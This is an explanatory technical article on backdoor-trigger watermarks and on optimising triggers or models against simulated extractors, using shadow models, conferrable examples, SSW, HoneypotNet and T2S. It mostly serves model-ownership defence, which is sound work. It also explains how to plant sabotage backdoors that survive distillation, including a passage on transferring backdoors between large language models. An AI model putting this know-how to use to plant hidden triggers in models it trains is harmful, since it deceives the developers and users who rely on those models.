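# Training backdoor triggers against a simulated attacker so that they survive model extraction

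## Why do ordinary backdoor triggers disappear when a model is copied?

A backdoor trigger is an input, or a pattern added to inputs, that makes a machine-learning model return an answer someone chose in advance. Triggers began as a form of sabotage. Someone training a model for a customer could hide a trigger in it and activate it later. Researchers then adapted the technique to help owners detect copies of their models. The owner plants a secret trigger, and if a competitor's model gives the chosen answer to it, the owner has evidence that the competitor copied the model. Researchers call a trigger used this way a watermark.

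Most backdoor triggers used to mark a model are lost in one common way of copying, in which the copier never obtains the model's files and instead trains a new model on its answers. Some methods therefore simulate the copying in advance. The owner trains a practice copy and adjusts the trigger, or the protected model itself, until the practice copy inherits the trigger. How much this helps against copiers who work differently from the simulated one mostly has to be tested by experiment.

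### Planting and checking a trigger

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into ten kinds of object. A classifier computes a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, *DAWN*, 2019). The full list of probabilities is called a soft label, and the top class alone is called a hard label. For example, a photograph might receive the soft label "cat 0.80, dog 0.15, everything else 0.05" and the hard label "cat".

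To plant a trigger, the owner adds a small number of deliberately mislabelled inputs to the training data. A neural network can learn these extra associations with little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, because it has many parameters that matter little for its main task. The mislabelled inputs may be training images stamped with a word or logo, images with a fixed pattern of noise, or images unrelated to the task, such as abstract art.

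Checking a suspect model is a matter of sending it the triggered inputs and counting. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, generate 50 artificial inputs from a secret key and give each a randomly drawn label. A model unconnected with the key will match any one of those labels with probability 1/*C*, where *C* is the number of classes. The chance that it matches at least *M* of the 50 is then

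$$p=\sum_{j=M}^{50}\binom{50}{j}\left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{50-j}.$$

With ten classes, luck alone yields about 5 matches, and the owner needs 14 to push *p* below one in a thousand.

Many other schemes assign a single class to all triggered inputs and report the share that receives it, the trigger success rate. This rate means little by itself, because a model that is not a copy may also favour that class. It needs to be compared with the rate for an independent model, meaning one trained for the same task without the protected model's outputs. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires that copies retain a mark (robustness) and that independent models do not show it (integrity).

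### How an extraction runs

Model extraction means training a copy of a model on the answers the model gives to queries. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a very simple procedure in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*. The extractor collects unlabelled images from the same field as the protected model's training data, sends each one to the model's public interface, and records the hard label it returns. The extractor then trains a new network from random weights on these pairs of images and labels. For one network with 0.46 million parameters, 50,000 queries were enough.

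In symbols, if *F* is the protected model, *G* the copy and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the queries, the extractor chooses the weights of *G* to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(F(x_i),\,G(x_i)\big),$$

where ℓ measures disagreement: usually the cross-entropy for hard labels and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance between two probability distributions, for soft ones. Computing time is not what the extractor saves. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Shafieinejad and colleagues needed 158 to 244 minutes to extract models that had taken 112 to 178 minutes to train. The saving lies in the labelled data, which the owner had to collect and the extractor did not.

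Much of the later argument depends on the choices an extractor makes, the first of which is where to get queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) separates extractors who have data from the protected model's own field, those who only have data from another field, and those who have no real data. In the last case, called data-free extraction, the extractor trains a second network, a generator, to synthesise queries while the copy is learning. Some extractors use a mixed strategy, taking a few real examples and making small computed changes to them to produce more.

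Services also differ in whether they return soft labels or only hard ones. Withholding soft labels is partly meant to make copying harder, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds extraction feasible with hard labels alone. The extractor also picks the copy's architecture, normally without knowing the original's, and may guess at it or start from a large public model. An extractor who has some true labels can add them to the training. Once the copy is made, the extractor can train it further on clean data, delete small weights, store the weights at lower precision, or run a second extraction on it. Any of these steps may weaken a trigger that survived the first extraction.

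Extraction uses the method of distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher, sometimes using true labels as well. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Extraction involves much the same training step and differs mainly in permission and access. A developer distilling its own model has the soft labels, the training data and usually the true labels, while an extractor may have none of these. The distinction matters commercially. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of extracting capabilities from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

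### What the extractor's data leave out

Triggers vanish mainly because the sum in the extraction formula covers only the extractor's queries, and the extractor, who does not know the trigger, has no reason to include it in them. The training loss therefore does not measure how the copy responds to triggered inputs. Two copies can match the protected model on every query and still respond differently to those inputs.

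Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, work this through on a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are two numbers between 0 and 1, and it should answer 1 when their sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The trigger is *x*₂ = −1, a value that never occurs in ordinary data, and the chosen answer to it is always 1. The following network does both jobs:

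$$F(x_1,x_2)=\sigma\big(R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+1\big).$$

Here *R* replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ turns the bracket into a probability, so the answer is 1 whenever the bracket is positive. For ordinary inputs the bracket reduces to *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. At *x*₂ = −1 it reduces to *x*₁, which is positive, so the trigger fires.

An extractor who queries this network with ordinary inputs gets a copy whose bracket is 0.96*R*(*x*₁) + 1.08*R*(*x*₂) − 1, which is nearly the same rule on ordinary inputs. At *x*₂ = −1, however, the bracket is at most −0.04, so the copy outputs 0 and the trigger no longer works. The neuron that carried the trigger in the original, *R*(*x*₂ + 2), also took part in the ordinary task, but this was not enough to preserve the trigger because the copy could fit the same answers without that neuron.

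In larger networks, the trigger often shares even less with the main task. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, using a three-by-three-pixel white square in the corner as the trigger, and recorded which neurons responded. Triggered digits activated different neurons from clean ones, and fewer of them. They found the same pattern in a deeper network. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw a similar split in an image classifier whose triggers were abstract pictures. These activation patterns show that the two tasks use different neurons, but not that this separation causes the trigger to be lost. The toy network loses its trigger without any clean separation. Still, the separation makes the loss unsurprising, because an extractor can reproduce everything the main task needs without copying the part that responds to the trigger.

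Researchers have proposed a remedy for each cause. Jia and colleagues, among others, tie the trigger to the features of the main task. Szyller and colleagues give false answers to a small share of the extractor's queries so that the extractor's data contain a trigger.

### How complete the loss is

Early proponents of trigger marks held that a copier could hardly remove a mark without knowing its trigger. Shafieinejad and colleagues tested this in 2019, using the extraction described above on three kinds of trigger: stamped content, fixed noise and abstract images. On handwritten digits, the copies gave the chosen answer to between 8.5% and 9.6% of triggered inputs, no better than guessing among ten classes, and lost at most 0.3% of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 8.1%, 3.4% and 20%, with accuracy losses of 2.4% to 3.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the rate was 1%. Only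 the 20% rate, for abstract images, was clearly above chance. The researchers' explanation was that a trigger scheme splits the inputs into two disjoint populations, ordinary and triggered, and that an extractor who samples only ordinary inputs copies only the model's behavior on those.

In October 2026, Poursiami and colleagues repeated the test on hyperdimensional classifiers, which turn each input into a vector of 10,000 numbers and compare it with one stored vector per class. They tested three such classifiers, and ordinary neural networks for comparison, on two image sets, a set of spoken letters and a set of phone motion-sensor readings. The extractor had data that the owner had not used, received only hard labels, and trained a new model of the same architecture. The copies agreed with the originals on 85% to 98.5% of predictions, but their trigger matches fell to between 2.7 and 9.3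 out of 50, depending mostly on the number of classes, and every copy failed verification. For handwritten digits, the original neural network matched all 50 triggers, while its copy matched 5 despite agreeing with it on 98.5% of predictions.

In the same study, when the attacker instead had the model itself and continued training it on that data, the neural networks kept at least 49.7 of their 50 matches and the two better hyperdimensional classifiers kept at least 42.3. So the trigger survived further training on clean data but disappeared when the attacker started with a blank model and had only the original model's answers to learn from. The result is clear, but it covers only one kind of trigger (artificial inputs far from the task's data) and one kind of answer.

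The loss is less consistent with other triggers and extractors. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) gave the extractor the original training inputs, the right architecture and hard labels. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of triggers embedded in the ordinary way fell from 100% to between 0% and 27.5%. Other embedding methods, none of which simulates an extractor, sometimes preserved far more. In the same type of network, one of these methods retained 96.5% success when the triggers were unrelated images, but only 7.5% when they were images stamped with text.

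Yang and colleagues also varied the extraction method. The table gives their success rates for two ordinary triggers, rounded to whole percentages, with the soft-label result before the slash and the hard-label result after it. In the "few real images" column, the extractor expands a small sample of the training data, and in the "public images" column, the extractor selects queries from a large pool of other pictures.

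| Task and trigger | Independent model | Few real images | Public images | Data-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, corner patch | 10 | 26 / 14 | 39 / 12 | 99 / 85 |
| Fashion-MNIST, unrelated images | 1 | 96 / 93 | 27 / 5 | 94 / 96 |
| CIFAR-10, corner patch | 9 | 10 / 9 | 9 / 9 | 32 / 55 |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated images | 19 | 32 / 20 | 57 / 47 | 53 / 49 |
| CIFAR-100, corner patch | 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 8 / 22 |
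| CIFAR-100, unrelated images | 1 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 6 | 0 / 0 |

Some of the high numbers are suspect. The data-free copies behind the 53% and 49% for CIFAR-10 classified only 17% and 23% of ordinary images correctly, and classifiers that poor may be giving the same answer for a large share of all images. The 96% and 93% for unrelated images on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, are harder to dismiss because those copies were good. Synthetic queries look unlike anything in the training data and may resemble the trigger by accident, which is a plausible explanation for the data-free results, though Yang and colleagues did not test it.

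A backdoor can also pass to the copy through soft labels. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) points out that clean inputs which resemble triggered ones receive a slightly higher probability for the chosen class, so the probabilities can carry traces of a trigger even when no query contains it. In the table, soft labels usually preserve more of the backdoor than hard labels do, with the data-free copies as the main exception.

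The general pattern still extends beyond images. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve extraction methods against defended graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items. Most of the trigger-based and weight-based marks that verified almost perfectly on the protected model lost much of their signal in the copy. Standard triggers in language models also mostly fail to transfer because they are too rare in the distillation text, according to earlier work cited in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a trigger partly transferred through unrelated number sequences when the student and teacher had the same base model.

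### Rehearsing the extraction

In shadow training, the owner runs an extraction too. The owner cannot see the extractor's copy, so they train a stand-in, the shadow model, on the protected model's outputs and try the trigger on it. If the trigger fails, the owner uses the error to work out in which direction to adjust either the trigger or the protected model's weights. One family of methods changes the trigger. Another, which includes *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the trigger and changes the weights. The owner then updates the shadow model and repeats the cycle. The extractor's queries still do not contain the trigger, but the owner hopes that the protected model's answers to ordinary queries will now push any model that learns from them towards the chosen answer.

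It is doubtful that the trigger will work in every copy of the model, because the owner has tuned it on a single copy, made in one way. Mei and colleagues give that copy, the shadow model, the protected model's own architecture and training data. They call this the worst case because nobody is better placed to copy a model than an extractor who knows both. Shafieinejad and colleagues also gave their extractor the original architecture, but they did so because they expected triggers to pass more easily between similar models and wanted to make removal as hard as possible for themselves. If they were right, the best-informed extractor is the one least likely to remove the trigger, and success on the shadow model doesn't show whether the trigger would work in a copy made with another architecture, other queries or poorer labels.

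## How is a trigger optimised against a simulated attacker?

An owner who wants a trigger to survive copying has two problems to solve, one inside the other. The inner problem is the extractor's: train a shadow model to match the protected model's answers. The outer problem is the owner's: find a trigger to which that shadow model, once trained, gives the chosen answer. Researchers call this bi-level optimisation, because the owner cannot judge any trigger without first solving the inner problem. In symbols, the owner wants

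$$\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\big(a,\,S_t(x\oplus t)\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad S_t=\arg\min_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\big(F_t(x),\,S(x)\big).$$

Here *t* is the trigger, *x* ⊕ *t* is an ordinary input with the trigger applied, and *a* is the chosen answer. As in the extraction formula, 𝔼 means an average over inputs and ℓ measures disagreement. *F*ₜ is the protected model after the owner has planted *t* in it, and *S*ₜ is the shadow model that best matches *F*ₜ on ordinary queries. The inner problem contains no triggered inputs, as in a real extraction.

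The owner can't see the extractor's copy or queries, so the formula is a compromise. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, first write the objective for the real copy, then replace the copy with the shadow model and the queries with images the owner has gathered.

### Why the owner alternates

The trigger affects the shadow model's answer in two ways. It is part of the input, and it influences the shadow model's weights, because the shadow model learned from a protected model that the owner had trained on the trigger.

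The effect through the input is easy to compute. With the weights held fixed, standard software calculates how the error would change if each pixel of the trigger became slightly brighter or darker. These sensitivities form the gradient, and the owner shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers the error. The effect through the weights is much harder to compute, because the owner would need to know how two complete training runs would have ended if the trigger had been slightly different. Repeating the training for every small change would take too long. Shafieinejad and colleagues needed at least 158 minutes for one extraction on CIFAR-10, so a thousand-step search would take about 110 days at that speed, not counting the time to retrain the protected model.

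Researchers therefore train the shadow model for a while with the trigger fixed, adjust the trigger with the shadow model fixed, train the protected model on the new trigger, and repeat. Each adjustment ignores the trigger's effect through the weights, but the next round partly corrects for this because the next shadow model learns from a protected model that already contains the new trigger. Wang and colleagues also alternate, but they treat the trigger as part of the inner problem and the protected model's weights as part of the outer one. Alternating keeps the computation manageable, but it does not guarantee the best trigger or even convergence, because each adjustment is based on a shadow model that then changes.

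The problem is simpler if the owner plants no backdoor, because the protected model then doesn't depend on the trigger, and so neither do the shadow models. The owner can train the shadow models once, freeze them, and then search for inputs that work on them.

### A surviving trigger can still be useless

The toy network of Jia and colleagues shows what the objective still lacks. The copy of that network answered 1 whenever 0.96*R*(*x*₁) + 1.08*R*(*x*₂) − 1 was positive, and the trigger *x*₂ = −1 failed on it. Suppose the owner holds this copy fixed and looks for another value of *x*₂ that makes it answer 1 whatever *x*₁ is. Any value above 0.93 works, such as *x*₂ = 1.

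The search has found a trigger that survives extraction, but it is now an ordinary input that the network answers correctly. The network's task is to answer 1 when its two inputs add up to more than 1, which they do for every positive *x*₁ when *x*₂ = 1. Any well-trained model will therefore give the same answer, whether or not it is a copy. The owner must also require that independent models give a different answer.

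### Conferrable examples: mistakes that only copies share

*Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) made this condition half of its objective. The paper uses fingerprinting rather than a backdoor, which means that it leaves the protected model unchanged and looks for mistakes the model already makes.

A small, computed change to an ordinary input can easily make a model misclassify it, for example by labelling a photograph of a cat "dog". The changed input is called an adversarial example. Many adversarial examples also fool independently trained models for the same task, which makes them useless as evidence of copying. Lukas and colleagues wanted examples that fool the protected model and its copies but not independent models, which they called conferrable. They expected some to exist because an independent model learns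 to match the true labels, while a copy learns to match the protected model's labels, which are sometimes wrong. The copy should therefore pick up some errors that are peculiar to the protected model.

To find them, the owner trains 18 shadow models and 18 independent models on the owner's training data. The shadow models learn from the protected model's labels, while the independent models learn from the true labels. In the main experiments, which use CIFAR-10, all 36 models have the same architecture as the protected model, a small image network called ResNet20. The two groups therefore differ only in their labels and in the randomness of training.

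The owner then rates each candidate input *x* for a given wrong class:

$$\text{Confer}(x)=\text{Transfer}(\text{shadow},x)\times\big(1-\text{Transfer}(\text{independent},x)\big).$$

Transfer is the share of models in a group that assign *x* to that class. The score is 1 if every shadow model makes the mistake and no independent model does. It is 0 if all 36 models make the mistake or if none do. Because the score is a product, perfect transfer to the shadow models cannot compensate for transfer to the independent models.

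A share of models is a count, which jumps from one value to the next and gives the owner no gradient to follow. The search therefore uses the models' probabilities. It averages them over the shadow models to get *S̄*(*x*) and over the independent models to get *R̄*(*x*), and combines the two averages class by class:

$$C(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\bar S(x)\,(1-\bar R(x))\big),$$

where softmax rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose one small change to the cat photograph gives "dog" an average probability of 0.90 among the shadow models and 0.30 among the independent ones. The product is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. Another change might convince the shadow models even more, at 0.95, but raise the independent models to 0.80, and its product would be only 0.19. The search prefers the first change. While averaging, the method also drops 30% of the models' output values at random, presumably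 so that the search does not come to depend on a few of the models.

Starting from an unaltered image *x*, the owner looks for an altered version *x*′ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\log\max_{c}C_c(x')\;-\;\beta\,H\big(F(x),F(x')\big)\;+\;\gamma\,H\big(F(x'),\bar S(x')\big),$$

where *H* is the cross-entropy, which grows as two sets of probabilities diverge, and no pixel may change by more than a fixed limit. The part weighted by α falls as the combined score of the leading class *c* rises. The part weighted by β falls as the protected model moves away from its original answer, so it pushes the protected model into a mistake. The part weighted by γ falls as the shadow models come to agree with the protected model about the altered image.

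The owner accepts whichever wrong class the search reaches, because steering an image into a particular class is harder. The protected model's answer to the finished image becomes the answer to check for later. With a planted trigger, the owner instead chooses the answer first and trains the model to give it.

Lukas and colleagues set all three weights to 1 by default, then tried other combinations and scored the results on models not used in the search. When α was too small, the search did not converge and even the protected model did not give the target answer. The best combination, with α at 1 and the other two weights at 0.1, raised the average score from 0.40 to 0.49.

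Finally, the owner discards every image whose Confer score on the 36 models is below 0.95. An image therefore passes only if every shadow model makes the mistake and no independent model does. A single exception lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944.

An image that passes on these 36 models may still fail on others. Lukas and colleagues found that scores were nearly perfect on the models used in the search but averaged 0.49 at best on ten new ones, mainly because the new independent models often made the mistake too. The search had adapted to its own models, and the filter can make this worse by favouring images that happened to do well on them. They concluded that a larger group of models might help. The group has to be trained only once, but 36 models is a lot when even one is expensive to train. In a second experiment, on 100 classes of small ImageNet photographs, they used 14 shadow and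 15 independent models and allowed different architectures, which makes the group more varied without adding models.

### A shadow model for planted backdoors

*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced shadow models to research on backdoors planted for sabotage. In its scenario, someone publishes a large model that contains a hidden trigger, and a developer downloads it and distils it into a smaller model, for example to run on a phone. The publisher wants the trigger to pass to the smaller model but never sees that model. An owner facing an extractor is in much the same position, although the developer, unlike an extractor, has the published model itself and usually true labels.

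The publisher's shadow model imitates the distillation, and its response to the trigger shows whether the backdoor survives. To use that response, Ge and colleagues replaced the usual fixed stamp with a trigger that could be optimised. Each change to the trigger also changes what the published model learns, so information from the shadow model reaches the published model through the trigger.

*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) describes an objective in which one part pushes the model's output for any triggered image towards the chosen class. Another part penalises the size of the mask, which determines how much of the image the trigger covers.

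The shadow model probably matters because, unlike the published model, it never trains on the trigger. The published model can memorise almost any pattern. The shadow model trains only on clean images paired with the published model's answers, so it can respond to the trigger only through features it learned from those. To lower the shadow model's error, the optimisation has to move the trigger towards such features. Other students also learn from clean images and may acquire similar features, which would explain why a trigger tuned on one student could work on another.

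The same reasoning suggests that the trigger may also work on unrelated models, because they are likely to share the features that help to classify clean images. In the extreme case, the trigger becomes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes a model err on most inputs even if nobody planted it. Only one of the two pressures on the trigger, the penalty on the mask, works against this. When Wang and Zhao rebuilt the method, its CIFAR-10 trigger fired on clean models unless they made the penalty so heavy that the trigger mostly failed in students too. This may not matter to a saboteur, but an owner cannot use a trigger that fires on clean models as evidence of extraction.

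Training the models and the trigger together also took fairly little computation. Ge and colleagues report that it converged after 50 passes over the training data on CIFAR-10 and 70 on a set of German traffic signs, whereas normal training takes almost 200. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) later adapted the idea to text in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*. Words cannot change by small amounts as pixels can, so the method uses the shadow model's gradients to guide its choice among candidate words.

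### SSW: one shadow model to persuade and another to resist

*Deep Neural Network Watermarking against Model Extraction Attack* (Tan, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) combines the two lines of work. Its method, symmetric shadow model based watermarking (SSW), plants triggers that can change during training, as in the backdoor attack, and tests them on a model that is not a copy of the watermarked one, as in the search for conferrable examples.

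The owner works with three models. The protected model trains on the ordinary data and the triggers together. A positive shadow model trains on data that the protected model has labelled, and it represents the copies an extractor might make. A negative shadow model trains on the ordinary data with its true labels, and it represents independent models. For each trigger input *t* with chosen answer *a*, the owner wants

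$$F(t)=a,\qquad P(t)=a,\qquad N(t)\neq a,$$

where *F* is the protected model, *P* the positive shadow model and *N* the negative one.

Lukas and colleagues impose almost the same conditions, with 18 models in place of *P* and 18 in place of *N*. The main difference is how the owner satisfies *F*(*t*) = *a*. Lukas and colleagues leave the protected model unchanged, so they have to search for inputs that it already gets wrong. In SSW the owner can train the protected model to give the chosen answer, which leaves more freedom to find triggers that meet the other two conditions. The trigger also becomes part of what the protected model has learned, so a copy trained on its answers to ordinary queries may learn some of it too.

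Mei and colleagues describe a round of SSW in three steps. The owner first adjusts the trigger inputs to reduce the positive shadow model's error on them, then trains the protected model on the adjusted triggers. The owner then distils the protected model into the positive shadow model again, so that the next round starts with a shadow model that reflects the latest changes. The owner trains the negative model in advance and does not update it during these rounds.

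Without the negative model, the owner could end up in the same position as with *x*₂ = 1 in the toy network. Suppose the chosen answer is "truck". An easy way to get that answer from the positive shadow model is to alter the trigger image, step by step, until it has the features of a truck. The protected model and every copy would then answer "truck", but so would any other competent classifier. The negative model would also answer "truck", which violates the third condition, so the optimisation has to find a different change.

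How well this works depends on how typical the negative model is. SSW can use several negative models, according to Mei and colleagues. With only one, the search may settle on triggers that this model happens to reject but other independent models accept. Lukas and colleagues had a similar problem even with 18 negative models. Triggers can also adapt to the quirks of a single positive shadow model, but that model changes from round to round, which may make this harder.

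SSW uses the positive shadow model's error to update the triggers, so the error affects the protected model only through the new triggers. T2S, Mei and colleagues' own method, uses the error to update the protected model directly.

Tan and colleagues let an owner embed the triggers either by fine-tuning an already trained model or by including them from the start when training a new one. In either case, the owner then keeps only the triggers best suited to proving ownership, since some will have met the three conditions better than others. To check a suspect model, the owner can count matches or use a statistical test.

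### What the methods simulate and what they hold fixed

The table sets the three methods side by side.

| | Lukas and colleagues | Ge and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | Individual images | One pattern for all images | A set of trigger images |
| Protected model | Fixed | Learns the trigger as it changes | Learns the triggers as they change |
| Shadow models | 18, fixed during the search | One, updated repeatedly | One, updated repeatedly |
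| Independent models | 18, fixed during the search | None | One or more, fixed during the search |
| Final selection | Score of at least 0.95 | None, as there is only one trigger | Triggers best suited to verification |

Leaving the protected model fixed preserves its accuracy and lets the owner apply the method to a model already in use. But it limits the owner to mistakes the model already makes. Planting a trigger removes that limit but requires further training, which must preserve the model's performance on its ordinary task.

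The three methods simulate similar attackers, who train a new model on real images suited to the task, using the protected model's answers. Lukas and colleagues use the owner's own training images for this, and Wang and Zhao point out that the backdoor attack likewise assumes that the publisher and the developer share a data set. None of the methods simulates an attacker who synthesises queries, or one who prunes or fine-tunes the copy afterwards.

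Lukas and colleagues explicitly base their search on the assumption that inputs conferrable on a representative set of models will also be conferrable on models the owner has never seen. Their 36 CIFAR-10 models share one architecture and one set of training images, so they can represent other attackers only if those two choices have little effect on which mistakes a copy inherits.

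## How is the protected model itself trained against a simulated attacker?

SSW changes the protected model only indirectly, by giving it new triggers to learn. Two later methods change it more directly. HoneypotNet, which Wang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, gives the model a new last layer and trains that layer to pass on a weakness. T2S, which Mei and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the triggers fixed and calculates how the protected model's weights affect the shadow model's response to those triggers.

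### HoneypotNet: a new last layer

Wang and colleagues considered an owner who can change only the model's answers and cannot retrain it, perhaps because someone else trained it and the training data are unavailable. This owner also cannot tell an extractor's queries from a customer's.

An image classifier works in two stages. Most of the network turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into a score for each class. HoneypotNet leaves the first stage alone and replaces the last layer with another of the same kind:

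$$H(x)=W\,\varphi(x)+b.$$

Here φ(*x*) is the list of features, *W* holds one weight for each pair of feature and class, and *b* holds one constant per class. The protected models in the experiments were ResNet34 networks, which have about 21 million weights and 512 features. For ten classes, the new layer has only 5,130 weights to train.

The new layer's answers have to create a backdoor in the copy even though the extractor's images contain no trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a universal adversarial perturbation as the trigger, which exploits a weakness that image classifiers already have and often share. The new layer only has to make one such weakness, known to the owner, more likely to appear in the copy. The usual kinds of backdoor were unsuitable because extraction tends to lose a trigger that is unrelated to the task, and tying the trigger to the task's features would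 mean retraining the whole model.

Training runs for 30 rounds. Each round starts with a practice extraction, in which the owner sends images to the model with its new layer, records the probabilities, and trains a shadow model on them for five epochs (passes over the images). The owner then holds the shadow model fixed and spends five epochs adjusting the trigger so that the shadow model gives the chosen answer to it. In the last five epochs, the owner fine-tunes the new layer on the updated trigger. Its objective is

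$$\min_{H}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ell\big(F(x),H(x)\big)+\ell\big(a,H(x\oplus t)\big)\Big],$$

where *F* is the original model, *t* the trigger and *a* the chosen answer. The first part keeps the new layer's answers close to the original ones. It needs no true labels, so any images will do. The second part trains the layer to give the chosen answer when the trigger is present. The shadow model *S* and the trigger come from the two inner problems:

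$$S=\arg\min_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\big(H(x),S(x)\big),\qquad t=\arg\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\ell\big(a,S(v\oplus t)\big).$$

The images *v* are a small set that must suit the model's task and represent its classes about equally. Wang and colleagues suggest collecting them online. To adjust the trigger, the owner raises or lowers each pixel value by the same small amount, whichever reduces the shadow model's error. A mask confines the trigger to a square patch, which replaces the pixels beneath it.

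In these formulas, both the shadow model and the trigger depend on the new layer. But the fine-tuning step treats the trigger as fixed, so no gradient flows from the shadow model back to the layer. The shadow model's error reaches the layer only through the trigger, as in SSW. Unlike SSW, HoneypotNet has no negative model to keep the trigger from working on independent models.

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to fine-tuning, which makes the response to the trigger part of the layer's normal function, which the extractor then copies. This may happen because the layer cannot create new features, so it can learn the trigger only by reweighting features that the patch activates. Ordinary images activate some of the same features, so their soft labels should carry traces of the trigger.

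Wang and colleagues used a ResNet18 for the shadow model, which made it smaller than the protected model. Its queries were 5,000 images drawn at random from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. The extractors instead took their queries from the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. This mismatch was deliberate, since an owner would not know which images an extractor would use. The patch measured 6 by 6 pixels on the small CIFAR images and 28 by 28 on larger ones.

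Wang and colleagues describe the method as needing little computation but give no running times. Over 30 rounds, the shadow model trains on at most 750,000 images, counting repeats, which equals 15 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set. Copies made with five extraction methods gave the chosen answer on 57% to 92% of triggered images. Rates this high also let the owner disrupt a copy by adding the patch to its inputs, which is the method's second purpose.

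### T2S: fixed triggers and a trainable model

T2S works with several kinds of trigger, but by default Mei and colleagues build them from features of a real class. For CIFAR-10, they take a classifier without a watermark and compute a pattern that pushes its predictions towards "truck". They then add the pattern to 500 images and label them all "frog".

Mei and colleagues train no independent models, because their triggers are fixed and so cannot drift towards the features of the chosen class. SSW needs its negative model to control that drift. The default triggers should even push independent models towards "truck", which is not the answer the owner is looking for.

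Before the simulation starts, the owner trains two models for 40 epochs each. One trains only on the ordinary task and becomes the shadow model. The other trains on the ordinary data and the triggers together, as in conventional watermarking, and becomes the protected model. At this point the protected model responds to the triggers, but copies extracted from it mostly would not.

The owner then alternates between updating the two models. The shadow model first takes one training step towards the protected model's probabilities on 100 ordinary images. The owner measures the updated shadow model's error on 100 triggers and uses it to adjust the protected model. With 50,000 training images, an epoch contains 500 of these rounds, and the main experiments ran for three epochs. Mei and colleagues also extracted real copies after each epoch. The copies' trigger success rate rose sharply after the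 first epoch, while accuracy on ordinary images dipped slightly and then recovered.

### The gradient through the shadow model

To adjust the protected model, the owner needs to know how its weights, *w*, affect the shadow model's error on the trigger. The connection runs through the shadow model's training step. If *s* stands for the shadow model's weights before the step and λ for the step size, the weights afterwards are

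$$s'=s-\lambda\,\nabla_{s}\,\ell\big(F_w(x),S_s(x)\big).$$

The protected model's answer *F*_*w*(*x*) appears in this formula, so *s*′ depends on *w*. Let *L* be the updated shadow model's error on the trigger. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial s'}\cdot\frac{\partial s'}{\partial w},\qquad \frac{\partial s'}{\partial w}=-\lambda\,\frac{\partial^{2}\,\ell\big(F_w(x),S_s(x)\big)}{\partial w\,\partial s}.$$

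The first factor measures how the trigger error changes with the shadow model's weights, and the second measures how those weights change with the protected model's weights. The training step already contains a gradient, so the second factor is a derivative of a derivative, which is why Mei and colleagues call the method second-order.

With soft labels, the result has a form that is easier to interpret. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Teach with Student Feedback*, derived it for a different purpose, which was to help a large language model teach a smaller one. For a single query it reads

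$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(\nabla_{s'}L\cdot\nabla_{s}\log S_c(x)\Big)\,\nabla_{w}F_c(x).$$

The bracket contains one number for each class *c*. A negative number means that a higher probability for that class on this query would lower the shadow model's trigger error. Suppose the query is a photograph of a cat, the chosen answer to the trigger is "frog", and the number for "frog" is negative. The update then pushes the protected model to give "frog" a little more probability on the cat photograph. This spreads the trigger's influence over the answers to ordinary images.

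The full update also protects the ordinary task:

$$w\leftarrow w-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}+\alpha\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial w}\right).$$

*U* is the protected model's error on ordinary images with their true labels, μ is the step size, and α is the utility weight. A higher α preserves more accuracy but weakens the trigger in copies. Mei and colleagues set α to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100.

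This gradient accounts for only one training step ahead. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020) used the same shortcut in *Meta Pseudo Labels* to improve a teacher using its student's results. They note that the gradient is straightforward to calculate with soft labels, but has to be estimated differently with hard labels sampled from the teacher. T2S simulates soft labels. Its simulation is shorter than a real extraction, and it also starts with a shadow model that is already a competent classifier, whereas most extractors train a new network from random weights.

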